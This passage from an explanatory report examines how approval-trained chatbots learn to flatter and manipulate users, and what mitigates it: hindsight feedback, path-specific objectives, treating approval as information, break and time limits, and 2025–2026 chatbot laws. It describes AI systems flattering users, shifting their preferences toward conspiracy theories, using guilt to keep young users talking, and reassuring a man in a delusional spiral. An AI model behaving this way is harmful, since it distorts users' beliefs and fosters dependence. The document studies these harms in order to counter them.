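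| | Assistant trained on immediate judgements | Assistant trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. The results are good evidence that the timing of feedback matters when the consequences are quick and easy to check. The improvement carried over only slightly to a public test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better. The model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate judgements and 0.667 after training on hindsight.

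Hindsight is less useful if the consequences change the person who judges them. Whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on what the assistant led the customer to believe. But Bob will still be satisfied with his conspiracy theories next month, and the Claude users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Simulating the consequences of months of companionship would also be much harder than simulating those of one purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect would need more adaptive simulations.

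### Removing the reward for changing people

A developer could instead let the chatbot affect people but give it no credit for reward it gains by changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a general method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate for gain and its ideal state is hard to specify. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would want a company to specify the correct ones and reward a machine for instilling them.

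The method scores each action by imagining that the person's preferences develop as they would have if the agent had done something else:

score of a = expected reward if the agent does a, with preferences as they would be after ā

Here a is the action under consideration and ā is a default action the designers trust. The agent gets credit for pleasing the person as they are, but not for the part of the reward that depends on having changed them.

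In Bob's case, the system originally earned 100 points by showing him conspiracy theories at three steps. If his beliefs would not have changed by default, the new objective scores all three steps as if he still disliked the theories. The total is then −300, so the system no longer gains by converting him.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. The agent can take a long path for a reward of 1, or push the person into a river and take the short path for a reward of 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while an agent with the new objective takes the long path because it evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there. If the person ends up in the river by accident, however, this agent takes the short path. Similarly, if a friend converted Bob, a system that used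 his current beliefs as the starting point would readily supply him with more theories.

The new objective only removes the recommender's incentive to change preferences, so they can still change as a side effect. The penalty for preference shifts, by contrast, discourages the recommender from serving tastes that have moved away from a safe path.

Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues to test three ways of modelling what users' preferences would be without the agent's influence. One kept the starting preferences, one assumed that each user slowly came to like their favourite topic more, and one simulated the effect of random recommendations. All three slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Some drift remained as a side effect, because the simulated users became more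 interested in whatever they saw. Even a completely random recommender changed their interests somewhat.

The method is therefore safe only if the person's preferences are stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change them is unlikely to change them harmfully. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. Attachment to a chatbot may be less stable. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a friendly chatbot left users more inclined to seek AI companionship, even though it learned nothing from them and so had no incentive for the method to remove.

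Beyond a single step, developers cannot learn from experiments alone how a person would have developed under the default, so they need a simulation or strong assumptions. The researchers had written the rules for how users changed in the news service, but a company would have to guess them.

The same paper shows that several earlier proposals work in a similar way. One is to build a model of a person's preferences, freeze it, and use it to supply the reward. Another, called decoupled approval, asks for feedback on a different action from the one the agent took. A chatbot user, for example, might read one reply but rate another. If the first reply flatters the user into a generous mood, the extra approval goes to the other reply, so training reinforces flattery less. Decoupled approval would do little about a flattering reply that wins approval from someone who is only evaluating it.

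### Treating approval as information

People usually treat praise as information, not just as a reward. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) give the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing that way even after the mentor stops reading his work, when there is no more praise to collect, because he learned something about good writing from the praise.

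A machine that learned this way would treat a thumbs-up as evidence about which replies help people, and would gain nothing from the click itself. It would not keep repeating the same steps for praise, since confirming that a step is correct adds little once the machine knows it. It would also have less reason to make a user easier to please, because approval from someone who approves of everything carries no information.

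Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how this might work. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies contain good advice. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of plain replies with good advice and 30% of plain replies with bad advice. After a thumbs-up, the probability that a plain reply was good is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 67%

But suppose flattering replies get a thumbs-up 80% of the time, whether the advice is good or bad. The probability that a flattering reply was good is then

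0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8) = 50%

This is where it started, so the chatbot has learned nothing from the praise and has no reason to flatter more. These numbers are only an illustration, and a developer would have to measure how flattery affects real ratings. If the chatbot wrongly assumed that people judge flattering and plain replies in the same way, it would still conclude that flattery was good advice. Treating approval as information prevents an agent from collecting praise for its own sake, but it doesn't correct for misleading approval.

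By the same argument, extinction may have a limit in people. Users who treat a chatbot's praise as information may keep the beliefs it gave them even when the praise stops. If ChatGPT had stopped reassuring Allan Brooks, he might have lost the habit of asking it for reassurance but still believed in his discovery. Someone who believes a false story may need better evidence as well as less flattery.

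### Breaks, time limits and feed controls

Measures aimed at users can take effect without waiting for a developer to retrain a model, but many don't change the consequences that reinforce the habit. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, flattery influenced people just as much when they knew it came from an AI. Labeling a chatbot as a machine may therefore not weaken the effect of its flattery, though it may still prevent other kinds of deception.

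A reminder to take a break interrupts the conversation and gives the user a chance to think. It takes very little effort to add, but the user can dismiss it and go back to whatever was rewarding. In Brooks's case, a reminder every three hours would have appeared at most 100 times in 300 hours, and his repeated reality checks had not changed his course. A message from outside the conversation might have affected him differently from the chatbot's reassurance, but his case gives no particular reason to think so.

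A time limit is stronger because it restricts how much reinforcement a user can receive. With a limit of two hours a day, Brooks could have talked for only 42 hours in three weeks. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, sessions of five to ten minutes were enough for people to become attached, and a two-hour limit would not have affected those sessions. A strict limit can also cut someone off in the middle of useful work or a difficult conversation.

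The evidence for feed controls is better because researchers have tested them on real users. Moving hostile posts down the feed made X users slightly warmer towards the opposing party. Switching off the algorithm had no clear effect on political attitudes, perhaps because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. Controls may therefore work better before a feed has changed a user's habits, or they may need to help users undo those changes, for example by listing the accounts they began following because of the algorithm.

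Neither experiment tested whether a control would break a cycle, and it is unclear how many people would choose to use one. Researchers made the changes for the participants in these experiments, and a person who enjoys an infuriating feed might switch the control off.

### What lawmakers have done

A draft of SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots, would have regulated reinforcement directly. According to a legislative analysis, it would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards on a "variable reinforcement schedule", which means at unpredictable times or after an unpredictable number of actions, as a slot machine does. Behaviour learned this way tends to persist, like the tantrums of a child whose parents give in only occasionally. The draft also covered encouraging people to use the chatbot more, which might have included pleading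 with someone who was saying goodbye.

The clause was still in the bill in July 2025, but it is not in the version that Governor Gavin Newsom approved in October, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). Built In reports that legislators dropped the limit on rewards during negotiations, and that some safety advocates then withdrew their support. The clause might have been difficult to apply to a chatbot anyway, because almost any conversation contains an occasional good joke or kind remark that arrives unpredictably, and these are harder to identify than a slot machine's payouts.

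Under SB 243, in force since January 2026, companies must tell people that a companion chatbot is artificial if they might reasonably think it is human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. These rules may prevent serious harm, but they do not stop a company from training a chatbot on approval or time spent.

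In September 2026 Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. By default, chatbots for children must not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications. The law also imposes time limits. Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027.

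Turning off memory and notifications affects the cycle more directly than a disclosure does, because it makes it harder for a chatbot to adapt to one child and removes messages that could draw the child back. The June 2026 version of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), went further by requiring measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needed to return often. It also covered "excessively sycophantic" replies, and defined sycophancy as validating users' preferences with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement.

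Including effects as well as purposes avoids a loophole, since a chatbot can learn to flatter without anyone intending it. But a regulator would still have to show that the flattery increased engagement. Cheng and colleagues found that people said they were more likely to return to a sycophantic adviser, while Kirk and colleagues found that a friendly chatbot's advantage in engagement shrank over a month. A company could cite the second result in its defence.

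| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Provisions that could weaken reinforcement | Disclosure, age and safety provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force | Break reminders for known minors, though only weakly | AI disclosure and a crisis procedure |
| California, Adam's Law | Signed, with most duties from July 2027 | Memory and notifications off by default, and time limits for children | Age checks, risk assessments and audits |
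| California, AB 1709 | Signed | No infinite scroll or autoplay for under-16s | Platforms may exclude under-16s instead |
| New York, S9051B | Signed | Restrictions on flattery, simulated emotion and the use of past confidences | Restrictions apply until a user proves to be an adult |
| European Union, KIDS Act | Proposed | No companion features likely to make minors emotionally dependent | Applies to services that minors can use |

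California's AB 1709 requires social media platforms either to stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or to keep those users out, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Infinite scroll removes a natural stopping point, and each new post may reward further scrolling. Removing infinite scroll could weaken the habit even if the platform ranks posts the same way. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the law defined addictive features so broadly that it would in effect ban under-16s from social media and cut them off from essential information.

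New York's law comes closest to addressing the behaviour that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. The law restricts twelve kinds of companion feature for users under 18. In a memo, the bill's sponsor described chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave and use guilt to keep them talking. Restricting such tactics addresses the pressure on users to stay, whether the chatbot learned to apply it from users or from lovers in fiction.

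The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, focuses on how chatbots affect users. Companion chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and the duty would extend to some general-purpose chatbots. The EU's AI Act already bans certain manipulative practices, but it was not designed with relationships between people and chatbots in mind. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a company could test for harm that may emerge only over time.

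Most of the stronger rules protect only minors, although some adults will benefit where companies cannot tell users' ages. A 47-year-old in a delusional spiral could lose that protection by proving their age. Legislators have reasons to hesitate to extend these rules to adults, since an adult may knowingly want an affectionate chatbot that remembers yesterday's conversation. A narrower rule for adults could allow affection but forbid chatbots from pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye.

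Roeingh's question is especially difficult to study in children, because the most direct test would give some of them a chatbot with features that researchers suspect of causing dependence. A company that already offers these features could instead remove them for a randomly chosen half of its young users and follow both groups for several months. If the children without the features found it easier to stop using the chatbot, the company would have evidence against the features without exposing anyone new to them. It would then need to remove them for the other half.
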